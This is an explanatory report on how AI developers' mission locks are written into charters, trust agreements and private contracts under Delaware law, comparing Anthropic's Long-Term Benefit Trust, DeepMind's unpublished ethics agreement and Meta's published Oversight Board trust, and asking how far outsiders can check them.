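# Confidential governance documents at AI labs, and whether outsiders can verify mission locks

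## The documents that hold a mission lock, and which of them the law makes public

A mission lock is a legal provision meant to stop a company's owners or managers from abandoning its stated public purpose. Several developers of advanced AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI, say that such provisions bind them. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the company's structure, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023) why it wanted more than a statement of purpose. Its founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI companies. So they looked for a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and still let it earn profits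 for investors.

A mission lock can be a statement of purpose, a special share that elects directors, or a veto over certain decisions. Each is written in a document, and either that document or the law behind it sets the amendment threshold, which is the share of votes and the consents needed to change a provision. Suppose two companies adopt the same clause putting safety before profit. At one, holders of a bare majority of the stock can delete the clause, while at the other, deletion requires 85% of the stock and the written consent of an independent trustee. Only the second company has much of a lock, so readers need to know the amendment threshold to judge how strong a lock is.

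A mission lock and the clause for amending it may be in different documents, some of them private. The table shows what usually applies to a private company under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and the trust that elects most of its board. Listing on a stock exchange brings disclosure duties that change several entries in the last column.

| Document | What it governs | Who signs or adopts it | Who can change it | Must a private company file it? |
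|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation (charter) | Purpose, classes of shares, special voting rights | The incorporators at first, an officer later | The board and the stockholders together | Yes, with the state |
| Bylaws | Internal procedure | Incorporators, directors or stockholders | Stockholders, and directors if the charter allows | No |
| Operating agreement | Control, purpose and profits of a limited liability company | The company's members | Whoever the agreement names | No, only a short certificate of formation |
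| Trust agreement | A trust's purpose and its trustees' powers | The person who sets up the trust, and the trustees | Whoever the agreement names, plus some routes in statute | No |
| Voting agreement | How certain shareholders vote | Those shareholders, usually with the company | The parties | No |
| Investors' rights agreement | Information, consent and similar rights | The company and its investors | The parties, often by a set majority of investors | No |
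| Side letter | Extra rights for one investor | The company and that investor | The same two parties | No |

### The charter and the bylaws

The charter creates the corporation. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires it to state the company's name, registered office, purpose and classes of stock (§ 102(a)). It may also contain almost any lawful rule for running the company, including one that requires more votes than the statute does (§ 102(b)(4)). The company delivers the signed charter to Delaware's Secretary of State, whose office must keep a copy permanently "as a public record" (§ 103(c)(8)). Anyone can therefore request a private company's charter and every amendment to it.

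Section 242 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* sets the ordinary route for an amendment. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable. The company then notifies its stockholders and, if holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve, files a certificate of amendment. The statute expressly lists the company's purposes among the things this procedure can change.

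The statute itself provides some protection. A class of shares votes separately on any amendment that would adversely alter its powers (§ 242(b)(2)), so a trust that holds all of a special class can block an amendment that would strip its shares of their votes. If a charter requires a supermajority for some action, only the same supermajority can remove that requirement (§ 242(b)(4)). Without that rule, holders of 51% could delete an 85% requirement and then take the action it had prevented.

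The amendment process gives outsiders no warning. The company notifies stockholders of the vote, and the amendment takes effect when the company files it, unless the document names a later time within 90 days (§ 103(d)). A company can also rewrite its charter through a merger agreement, which § 104 treats as part of the charter once filed. If a lock restricts "amendment" but omits mergers, the company may be able to avoid it through a merger.

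Anthropic's charter also makes it a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Taken alone, this status is a weak lock. Under the PBC subchapter of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a director meets the balancing duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve, and owes no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the benefit (§ 365(b)). Only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed, can sue over the balance (§ 367). At a private company worth $100 billion, 2% would be about $2 billion of stock. The company must report to stockholders on its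 public benefit at least every two years, but the public has a right to the report only if the charter or bylaws provide for that (§ 366). The subchapter also requires no special vote to drop the public benefit, so the ordinary majority under § 242 is enough unless the charter requires more.

Bylaws cannot contradict the charter. They can cover any matter related to the company's business and the powers of its directors, officers and stockholders. Stockholders can always amend them, and the charter may give the directors that power as well (§ 109). The section does not require the company to file bylaws or amendments to them. If a rule that a safety committee must approve certain releases is in the bylaws, the directors may be able to remove it at one meeting without any change to the Secretary of State's file on the company.

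### Operating agreements

A limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware has a certificate of formation instead of a corporate charter. Under § 18-201 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the certificate must give the LLC's name, registered office and registered agent, and the members may add other matters. The Delaware Division of Corporations supplies a form, *Certificate of Formation of Limited Liability Company*, and describes its contents as "the basic information required by statute".

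To check an LLC's mission lock, a person would want to read its operating agreement, which sets out who appoints the managers, what purpose they must serve, how profits are distributed and who can change any of these terms. The members sign this contract and normally keep it private. Under § 18-1101(i) of the Delaware Code, an agreement that chooses Delaware law is interpreted according to its own terms, so a reader can't work out what a particular LLC has promised from the statute alone. An outsider can use the public file to confirm that the LLC exists and find out where to serve it with a lawsuit, but usually can't learn much more. The privacy of operating agreements also affects corporations, because an LLC can hold a corporation's special voting shares. An outsider can then read the corporation's charter to learn what the shares can do, but would need the LLC's operating agreement to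 learn who decides how to vote them.

### Trust agreements, and trusts without beneficiaries

In a trust, trustees hold property, which can include shares, under duties that a trust agreement sets. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds the company's Class T stock, a special class with little financial value and the power to elect a majority of the board. The public charter describes that power. The trust agreement covers how the trustees take office, what they must aim at, and how the arrangement can end.

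Most private trusts have beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The LTBT has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a client alert from the Delaware law firm Morris Nichols, explains that the common law traditionally treated noncharitable purpose trusts as invalid. A Delaware statute, 12 Del. C. § 3556, makes them valid. People use them to keep a collection of cars or guns together, to maintain a cryogenically preserved person or animal, and, increasingly, to preserve the stewardship of a business.

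Someone must still be able to take the trustees to court. Delaware calls this person the "enforcer". The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* introduced the term in August 2025 for trusts of any age, including the LTBT. The trust agreement can appoint an enforcer. If it appoints none, or the last one can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate and trust disputes, can appoint one. The person who set up the trust may also sue, under § 3303(b) of the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*.

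Everyone else is in a weak position to enforce the trust. Unless the trust agreement provides otherwise, a third party may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but only if they have an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest", according to the text of § 3556 reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. That test is hard to meet when the trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, because nearly everyone's interest in that purpose is general. The agreement can also give one person exclusive standing to enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that the LTBT's agreement authorizes enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, though they gave no figures. The trust reduces these parties' control over the board. They have good reason to sue trustees who neglect the company's profits,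 but perhaps less reason to sue trustees who neglect its mission.

Delaware keeps no register of such agreements. It requires banks to record the plans of their common trust funds with a court office (§ 3307), but § 3556 contains no comparable requirement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong dated 7 October 2026, noted that the LTBT's agreement was not public and that the trust had no duty to file anything about it. The post predates Anthropic's public filing of its stock-market registration on 26 October.

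The parties to a trust can change it as privately as they created it. Section 3342 of the Delaware Code allows the person who set up an irrevocable trust, its serving fiduciaries and its beneficiaries to alter any provision by written consent, even if the change violates a material purpose of the trust. For a purpose trust with no beneficiaries, the 2025 act instead requires the consent of every serving enforcer in place of the beneficiaries', unless the agreement provides otherwise. It is unclear how § 3342 applies to a trust set up by a company, because the section's heading refers to a trustor who "is living". On its face, though, the section gives private parties more freedom than a court has. Section 3303(b) forbids a court to change a trust's purpose unless the purpose has become unlawful or the trust would otherwise serve no purpose.

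Trustees can also replace a trust's administrative terms by merging it with a newly written trust. Since July 2026, the original trust can continue under the new document with its name and accounts unchanged, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). Certain terms on who receives the trust's property must stay materially the same, but this gives little protection where the trust's value lies in its votes.

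A trust agreement can exclude § 3342 with an express clause. Only the agreement itself shows whether it does, so an outsider who has just the statute can't tell which of the possible routes it lists are open.

### Contracts among shareholders and investors

In a voting agreement, shareholders promise to use their votes in a particular way, most often to elect particular directors. Such a promise can reduce a charter right to a formality, as when a charter lets a trust elect four directors but the trust has promised to elect people whom someone else selects. loops raised this possibility about the LTBT. Anthropic's charter mentioned a Voting Agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party, and the agreement was not public. These facts are a reason to want to read the agreement, but they are not evidence that it contains such a promise.

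An investors' rights agreement entitles investors to information about the company and often requires their approval before the company takes certain listed steps. A side letter is a separate contract that gives one investor rights not found in the main investment documents. Other investors may not know about it, so it is probably the hardest of the seven documents for outsiders to find. Neither contract can change a charter on its own, but promises to investors may make a safeguard expensive for the company to keep.

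Charters can also depend on private documents. Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code lets most provisions of a charter depend on facts outside it, including a decision by "any person or body", so long as the charter explains clearly how those facts operate. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's public charter required the approval of either 61% of the directors or one investor-elected director for certain matters, but the list of those matters was in an agreement that outsiders could not read.

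### Quiet amendment

A quiet amendment is a change to a safeguard, or to any private document the safeguard depends on, that takes effect without anyone telling the public at the time. A change can be a quiet amendment even if it is lawful, sensible and well meant, and even if it is disclosed later.

Anyone can request a charter amendment filed in Delaware, but if the company doesn't announce it, someone has to think to look. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and within weeks loops was describing details as small as a 1,000-to-1 reverse split of the Class T shares. Outsiders can't find changes to an unpublished trust agreement or side letter this way, because there is no public file to check.

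Three questions about a safeguard are easy to run together:

- Is the text public?
- Who can change it, and with what votes or consents?
- Would anyone outside learn of a change?

Whether a document is public, whether the public version is current, and how hard the document is to amend are separate questions. A trust agreement might be secret but almost impossible to alter. A company might publish its trust agreement, later amend it, and leave the outdated version on its website. A charter is public and its amendments leave a record, but a simple majority may be able to rewrite it.

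Someone who reads only a company's public documents can be misled about its mission lock, as an invented例 example shows. Halden AI is a private Delaware corporation. Its charter, on file with the state, commits it to developing AI safely. A trust holds a single Class M share that elects three of the five directors, and any amendment to these provisions needs 85% of the stock and the trust's consent. Under another sentence in the charter, the Class M share loses its power to elect directors on the Release Date, "as defined in the Investors' Rights Agreement". That agreement is private, and it allows holders of 90% of the preferred stock to bring about the Release Date by declaring it.

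Two years later Halden needs money. The company and its investors sign a one-page change to the private agreement that lowers the threshold for the declaration from 90% to 60%. A week later, holders of 60% make the declaration, and the trust can no longer elect anyone. The charter has not changed, so Halden files nothing and the charter's 85% threshold does not apply. The trustees might argue in court that the charter did not explain the mechanism as clearly as § 102(d) requires. Anyone who ordered the charter from Delaware that month would still find the purpose, the trust and the 85% threshold in it.

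Halden's charter does contain one clue, a capitalized term defined elsewhere. In Anthropic's charter, loops looked for similar clues and found that "Founders" was defined in the unpublished Voting Agreement. The charter had no provision letting other shareholders override the LTBT, so loops inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement.

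## What companies have chosen to publish about their own safeguards

Delaware law did not require Anthropic to publish the LTBT's trust agreement, so for three years outsiders relied mostly on what the company and its lawyers chose to write about it. Anthropic described the trust on its website in September 2023. A month later Morley and colleagues, who had drafted the arrangement as the company's outside counsel, published a more detailed account. The agreement became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the exhibits.

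### Two accounts of Anthropic's trust

In its post, Anthropic outlined a trust in which five trustees with no financial stake in the company would use the Class T shares to elect and remove some of its directors. The number of directors they elect would grow at dates and funding milestones that Anthropic did not specify, and would become a majority of the board within four years.

Morley and colleagues gave some details that Anthropic's post left out. The trust would elect one of the board's five directors, then two, then three. They also described a separate agreement, not mentioned in the post, that lets the trustees ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This agreement may matter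 as much as some of the trustees' voting rights, because they need information to supervise the company.

The two accounts also describe the choice of trustees differently. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 post that the trustees would elect their successors. According to the lawyers, the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Anthropic mentioned consultation later, when it announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee. The 2023 statement was true, but readers probably thought the trustees were more independent of the company than the agreement made them.

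Anthropic also wrote that the Class T shares carry "protective provisions". In venture-capital contracts, that phrase usually means a right to block a decision. The trust's provisions only entitle it to notice of certain major actions, as Anthropic said in the same sentence, but a reader who knew the usual meaning and skimmed the post could easily have thought the trust had a veto.

### Who can change the trust

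Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a significant change to the trust or its powers. The trustees can agree on it with the stockholders. Until the trust can elect a majority of the board, the trustees can instead agree on it with the company's directors. A supermajority of the stockholders can also make the change without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers did not explain why the directors' role ends when it does. The likely reason is that once the trust elects most of the directors, their consent is little check on the trustees. The two groups could agree to enlarge the trust's powers without asking the stockholders.

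Anthropic's 2023 post left out this time limit and said the company expected most adjustments to come from agreement between the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. By October 2026, loops counted four seats for the trust on a board of seven. If the rule the lawyers had described still applied, the trustees and directors could no longer amend the trust together, though someone who had read only the post would think they could.

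Anthropic and its lawyers also gave somewhat different reasons for letting stockholders act alone. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wrote that people rarely get experiments right on the first try, which makes the stockholders' power sound like a way to repair design mistakes. The lawyers also called the trust an experiment, but they described the power as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions. By that description, stockholders might use it even when the trust is working as designed, if the trustees have done something that costs investors money.

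Both accounts state that the required supermajority rises over time, but neither gives a number, so both would be accurate whether the threshold were 75% or 85%. If the founders and employees held 20% of the votes, the other stockholders could strip the trust of its powers without their support at a 75% threshold, but not at 85%.

According to Morley and colleagues, the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments that could "materially alter" the trust or its rights. Outsiders could therefore look for the missing figures in the public charter, which did contain numerical thresholds. The lawyers described only these material amendments, and did not explain how lesser ones work or who decides which amendments count as lesser.

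A footnote to Anthropic's post shows how freely the parties could revise the arrangement in its early years. The company wrote a predecessor, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic redesigned it as the trust. Anthropic says it used the time to test and improve the structure, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. But an outsider in 2022 would have had no obvious way to learn that the safeguard existed, let alone that Anthropic was replacing it.

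### The argument that the trust might be powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (27 May 2024) that the published information was consistent with a trust that would lose its powers if it did anything stockholders disliked. He wrote the post for AI Lab Watch, his website on AI companies' safety practices.

His case starts from the failsafe, which lets stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees if enough of them act together. Nobody disputed this, because Anthropic and its lawyers had both said so in writing.

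He then pointed out that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing the size of the supermajority, and that a few investors, possibly Amazon and Google, might hold a large part of the stock. That same week, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told *Time* magazine that neither company owned voting shares, and that their votes would not count toward any supermajority needed to rewrite the trust's rules. This answers the concern about Amazon and Google if the arrangement stayed as Israel described it, but outsiders could not learn from it who did hold the voting shares.

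Stein-Perlman added that stockholders might never need to use the failsafe, because trustees who expect to lose their powers if they displease the stockholders may avoid displeasing them. This is plausible, but it depends on the same missing number, the share of stockholders needed to use the failsafe. Trustees have much less to fear if it takes nearly every stockholder than if it takes two thirds.

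He also cited the lawyers' statement that the company and certain groups of stockholders can enforce the trust, but admitted he did not know what the statement meant. This is the weakest part of his case because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, every purpose trust needs someone who can enforce it. A right to hold trustees to the trust's purpose does not by itself let anyone overrule them or dissolve the trust.

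Stein-Perlman's post also pointed to information Anthropic had not released. Vox had reported that the trust would elect a fifth director in the autumn of 2023, but by late May 2024 Anthropic had not announced whether this had happened, or who was on the board or the trust. Within days of the post, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, to the board. It later disclosed that two of the five original trustees had left before the post: Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024. These departures did not change the trust's legal terms, but they show that Anthropic's list of trustees could be out of date for months without outsiders knowing.

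Finally, he argued that publishing the agreement, or even just the percentages, would do Anthropic little harm unless the details were embarrassing. Since Anthropic had published neither, he thought the details were probably weak.

The strength of that inference depends on how often companies with strong agreements also keep them private. Suppose a reader initially thinks that weak and strong agreements are equally likely, and that 90% of companies with weak agreements would withhold them. If only 10% of companies with strong agreements would withhold theirs, a reader who finds nothing published should be 90% confident that the agreement is weak. If 60% would, the reader should be only 60% confident. These figures are invented, but the second case seems closer to normal practice, since private companies seldom publish their governance contracts.

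A commenter suggested that Anthropic might have hidden a strong agreement to keep investors from thinking its trust could cause chaos like that at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. But according to the same discussion, Anthropic's major investors probably knew the details already, which weakens this explanation.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked there, told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance in future. Another commenter said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that staff could not clarify the company's commitments beyond its official publications. If so, outsiders who noticed a gap in the official summary were unlikely to learn what was missing by asking.

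### Weak text and hidden text

Stein-Perlman claimed that the agreement gives the trust little real power, and that the public could not see the agreement and so could not judge it. Testing the first claim requires reading the agreement to find the thresholds, the exceptions and who holds the votes. The two summaries were enough to establish the second.

He was more confident of the second claim, as the "maybe" in his title suggests. He objected to the secrecy. He wrote that he was not arguing for the trust to have as much power as possible, and could see reasons for other groups to have some power over it. He asked Anthropic to publish how the trust could change and to commit to announcing any changes, though he thought it might be enough for an auditor to read the agreement and publish an impression of it.

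Some critics thought that even "maybe powerless" was too strong. One argued that "powerless" should apply only if investors could easily stop the trust from doing its job, for example with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Both published accounts mention a supermajority, which is evidence against a simple majority. But a trust that only a supermajority can override can still be weak if a handful of friendly investors make up that supermajority.

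The text was also only partly hidden, since anyone could order the charter on file in Delaware, which contained part of what Stein-Perlman wanted. He listed three public sources on the trust: Anthropic's post, the lawyers' account and the Vox article. He did not list the charter, although the lawyers had written that it used the same amendment rules as the private agreement.

Even after reading the agreement, outsiders would not know whether it works in practice until it is tested. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, thought that few boards and governance structures are very effective in practice, and that outsiders often find it hard to tell which ones are. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not make the decision last.

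### DeepMind's unpublished agreement

The public has had even less to go on with DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014. Hustad, in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, reported at the time that Google was setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. Three years later, the Guardian was asking where the board was, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

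*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, described an ethics board with much more power than an advisory board. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. Under the contract, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and the ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like abilities, that DeepMind built. Futurism, also drawing on Hodson's article, wrote that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board.

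The account of the contract came from an unnamed person familiar with the transaction. As far as is known, neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how it defines AGI, who decides that DeepMind has built it, or who sits on the board.

Outsiders also can't tell how the agreement can be changed. This matters because the parties to a contract can normally amend it whenever they both agree, and after the acquisition Google owned DeepMind. Unless the agreement gave an outsider some say, or protected DeepMind's decisions from its owner, Google might have been able to get the necessary consent from its own subsidiary. The agreement may well address this problem, and its secrecy is not evidence that it doesn't.

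### The Oversight Board's published trust agreement

Meta, by contrast, published the whole trust agreement for its Oversight Board as Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019). The board is a group of outside members who review the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. It doesn't govern AI development, but its legal form is close to the LTBT's, and the company created its purpose trust in 2019 under the same Delaware statute.

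The trust owns an LLC that runs the board's operations. The Oversight Board (2023) has also published the LLC's operating agreement, which gives the dates of earlier amendments in its opening paragraphs. Under the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the trust agreement takes precedence in a conflict, followed by the operating agreement, the board's charter (here a policy document, not a certificate of incorporation) and the bylaws. Readers can therefore tell which other documents could override a promise in the bylaws.

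The role of the trust's individual trustees includes protecting the board's independent judgment. The corporate trustee, originally part of the bank Brown Brothers Harriman, holds and administers the money. In June 2025, the individual trustees rewrote the agreement, with consent from Meta and the corporate trustee. The table compares the text attached to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) with the restated agreement that the Oversight Board (2025) published.

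| Decision | Who decided under the 2023 text | Who decides under the 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the trust agreement (§ 1.5) | The individual trustees, with the consent of Meta and the corporate trustee | The individual trustees, with Meta's consent; the corporate trustee must consent only if its own duties increase |
| Amending the LLC's operating agreement (§ 4.8.2) | Both kinds of trustee | The individual trustees |
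| Merging or liquidating the LLC (§ 4.8.2) | Both kinds of trustee, with Meta's consent | The individual trustees, with Meta's consent |
| Investing the trust's money (§ 4.1) | Nobody had a choice beyond one named money-market fund, unless Meta consented to other investments | The corporate trustee proposes a yearly plan; the individual trustees and Meta approve it |

The most important change is to the amendment clause. In 2023, almost any change to the agreement needed the consent of the individual trustees, Meta and the corporate trustee. Most changes now need only the individual trustees and Meta, which has kept its veto. Anyone who wants to weaken the trust therefore has one fewer party to persuade.

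It's debatable whether this weakened the safeguard. Power moved from the corporate trustee, a financial institution whose main job was administration, to the people charged with protecting the board, and the trustee agreed to the change. Readers can judge this only because both versions are public. If the Oversight Board had announced only that it had modernized the trust's administration, the announcement would have been accurate, but readers wouldn't have known about the lost veto.

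*How We Are Governed*, a summary published by the Oversight Board, describes the trust agreement as the document that "safeguards the Board's independent judgment from Meta". That description applies equally to the 2023 and 2025 texts of the agreement, and it leaves out that Meta must consent to any amendment.

Few people would guess from the summary that Section 3 of the agreement also lets Meta demand any or all of the trust's assets in exchange for property of equal value. The stated purpose is to make Meta the owner of the assets for federal income tax purposes. As written, the right covers even the trust's ownership of the LLC, although a court might read it more narrowly. The individual trustees now judge whether the property offered is of equal value, which was the corporate trustee's job under the 2023 text.

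Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that Meta's money to keep the board running through 2028 would go into the board's "irrevocable trust". The term is correct because Meta cannot cancel the trust, but it is easy to misread. The agreement can still be amended, and the current version's title page and opening paragraphs list six amendments dated between February 2020 and December 2025. The agreement also says that, with one limited exception, nobody has to contribute more money, so it does not guarantee the board's funding after 2028.

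Readers can also use the full text to check other people's claims. Quartz (2026) reported that the board would need changes to its legal documents before it could advise generative AI companies. This looks right for the board, whose stated purpose concerns Meta's content policies. But since August 2023, the trust's purpose has covered structures for content governance on "one or more online platforms", so the trustees might be able to set up a separate body for other companies, with Meta's consent. Whether a chatbot counts as an online platform is a question for lawyers, who can work from the published wording.

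This record is unusually open, but it has gaps. The title page mentions an amendment of 22 December 2025, but the combined text doesn't show which words changed that day and which changed in June. A reader would need the June version or the December deed to separate the two sets of changes. The agreement also doesn't explain why the parties wanted the corporate trustee to give up its veto.

### What a voluntary summary can establish

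A summary is most convincing where it includes something unflattering. Anthropic had little reason to invent a power for stockholders to overrule its trust, so outsiders could safely believe that the power existed, and Stein-Perlman built his argument on it. A good summary also shows readers where to look next. The lawyers did this when they mentioned that the charter used the same amendment rules.

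Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with commentary from the trust, and the company says it will publish such a report every year. The report is some evidence that the trustees are active and informed, but it does not establish what they could do if the stockholders opposed them.

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust, but a summary can't show that it is complete. Even if theirs is accurate, a definition or side agreement could contain a fourth way. Someone would have to read all the documents, including any that the trust agreement refers to, to rule that out.

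A summary also describes an agreement as it stood on one date. Now that Anthropic has filed the trust agreement, anyone can compare it with the accounts from 2023. If the two differ, either the summaries were incomplete or the parties amended the agreement in the intervening three years, and readers would need the earlier versions to tell which.

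## What state corporate records revealed about Anthropic and xAI

Two weeks after Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic's trust might be powerless, he obtained the company's charter, which he had left off his list of public sources. He reported on 12 June in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) that the State of Delaware had supplied the current version and its predecessors the day before. Another reader later paid $60 for the March 2025 version.

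The charter contained the kind of voting thresholds that both published summaries had left out. Stein-Perlman thought the thresholds were the only new information of even moderate importance, and that his earlier concerns still stood in some form. He found no major problems in the text, which made him slightly more optimistic, but he warned that he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

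### The vote needed to change the trust's position

To amend the charter's provisions on the trust's Class T stock, stockholders had to reach what the charter calls the Transfer Approval Threshold. They could do this in either of two ways. In a group vote, three groups of stockholders each had to approve the change. In a pooled vote, all the voting stock counted together. Stein-Perlman quoted the whole clause, which sets these figures:

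| | Before the figures rise | After the figures rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Group vote** (all three groups must approve) | A majority of the voting common stock held by the founders | At least 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders |
| | A majority of the Series A preferred stock | At least 50% of the Series A preferred stock |
| | A majority of the voting power of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the voting power of the other voting preferred stock |
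| **Pooled vote** | At least 75% of the voting power of all stock that votes generally | At least 85% of the voting power of all stock that votes generally |

Investors in a private company usually receive preferred stock, and Series A is the preferred stock from one early funding round. Non-voting preferred stock doesn't count in either kind of vote, and the trust's own Class T shares don't count in the pooled vote. The percentages are of the stock that exists, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. When the other requirements rise, the Series A requirement falls slightly, from more than half of that stock to at least half.

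The higher figures apply from the first anniversary of the "Final Phase-In Date", which the charter defines as 24 May 2027 or, if earlier, eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion. The charter doesn't record that determination, so someone with only the charter could not work out when the figures would rise. Stein-Perlman put the Final Phase-In Date in November 2024, and by that dating the higher figures took effect in November 2025. Without a determination by the board, they would have taken effect in May 2028. The increase is easy to misdate by a year, because November 2024 is also when the trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board.

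Amending these provisions also required approval from at least 75% of the board, or four of its five directors. The trust was due to gain the right to elect two directors in July 2024 and a third in November. Once it had filled two seats, the other three directors could not approve an amendment without the vote of at least one director the trust had chosen.

The charter gave the trust these seats, but outsiders could not tell from it whether the trust had filled them. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that Anthropic did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until 14 April 2026, about seventeen months after the trust was due to gain the right to elect one. According to loops, Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May and his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter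 let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie between them unless he had a conflict of interest.

### How large a block can stop an 85% vote

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, each voting share carries one vote, and its charter contains the higher set of figures. The holdings are invented.

| Holder | Shares (millions) | Votes if all stock can vote | Votes if the partners' stock cannot |
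|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 12 | 12% | 20% |
| Series A investors | 10 | 10% | 16.7% |
| Later investors | 20 | 20% | 33.3% |
| Employees | 18 | 18% | 30% |
| Strategic partners | 40 | 40% | None |

Shareholders with more than 15% of the votes can block a measure that needs 85% approval. When all the stock can vote, that takes more than 15 million shares. The founders have 12 million, so they would need other shareholders' votes to block it.

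If the partners' 40 million shares carry no vote, only 60 million shares count. Approval then takes 51 million votes, and any group with more than 9 million can block it. The founders can now block approval alone, although nobody has bought or sold a share. As a percentage of all the company's stock, the blocking threshold is 15% times the fraction that votes, which here is 15% × 60%, or 9%.

The partners go from being able to block the vote on their own to having no say, so Israel's statement that Amazon and Google held no voting shares mattered a great deal to Stein-Perlman's argument. The statement removed two possible opponents of the trust from the count, but it also increased every remaining voter's share of the vote.

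In the same example, the group vote requires 9 million of the founders' shares, 5 million of the Series A shares and 15 million of the later investors' shares, a total of 29 million votes, or 48%. Delaware law separately requires a majority of the voting stock for a charter amendment, so supporters would need a little over 30 million votes. That is still far fewer than the 51 million required in the pooled vote.

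The employees in this example hold 30% of the votes, twice the share needed to defeat the pooled vote. They could not defeat the group vote, because none of its three groups includes them. The founders could defeat both, since they make up a whole group themselves. A reader who knew only that changing the trust takes 85% of the vote would expect the employees to be able to block a change.

### Who could reach the threshold

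To apply this arithmetic to Anthropic, an outsider would need to know who held each kind of stock. A charter lists how many shares of each class the company may issue, but not who holds them. Stein-Perlman later tried to deduce the holdings by combining the charter with public information about funding rounds, but decided that this probably couldn't be done. For instance, some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and he couldn't tell which investors had which. From what he did learn, he tentatively concluded that the threshold was reasonable.

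Even a complete list of holders would go out of date when the company issued more stock. In the example, suppose the company sells 30 million new voting shares to an investor who wants to weaken the trust. The founders still have their 12 million votes, but these are now only 13.3% of the 90 million total. If all the other holders agree, their 86.7% meets the unchanged 85% threshold, and they win the pooled vote over the founders' objection.

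From July 2024, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust five calendar days before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power, so that the trust could intervene. The hypothetical sale would not have triggered this requirement, because the new shares would carry only a third of the votes. Stein-Perlman thought he would prefer a 2% threshold, but said he didn't know how much that would burden the company.

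The board was probably a better protection than the notice. loops reported that the September 2026 version required a simple majority of directors to approve new stock. If the trust had filled all its seats, its directors could refuse a stock sale that seemed designed to outvote the trust's supporters.

The group vote also depended on the unpublished Voting Agreement, which defined the "Founders" whose common stock was counted. Suppose one founder in the example holds 4 million of the founders' 12 million shares and opposes a change. The others hold 67% of the group's stock, less than the 75% they need. If the parties to the Voting Agreement then redefine "Founders" to exclude the dissenter, the others hold 100%, with no change to the charter's wording. Nothing in the public documents suggests that anyone at Anthropic planned this, but an outsider could not tell from the charter whether the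 Voting Agreement allowed it, or who would have to consent.

### Whether stockholders could override the trust

Stein-Perlman also noticed two provisions that seemed to make the threshold almost irrelevant. On his reading, Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while the Class T stock existed, and the stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it into ordinary shares. Even stockholders with 85% of the votes would therefore still need the trust's cooperation. He called this reading "crazy" and set it aside, suspecting he had misunderstood one of the provisions.

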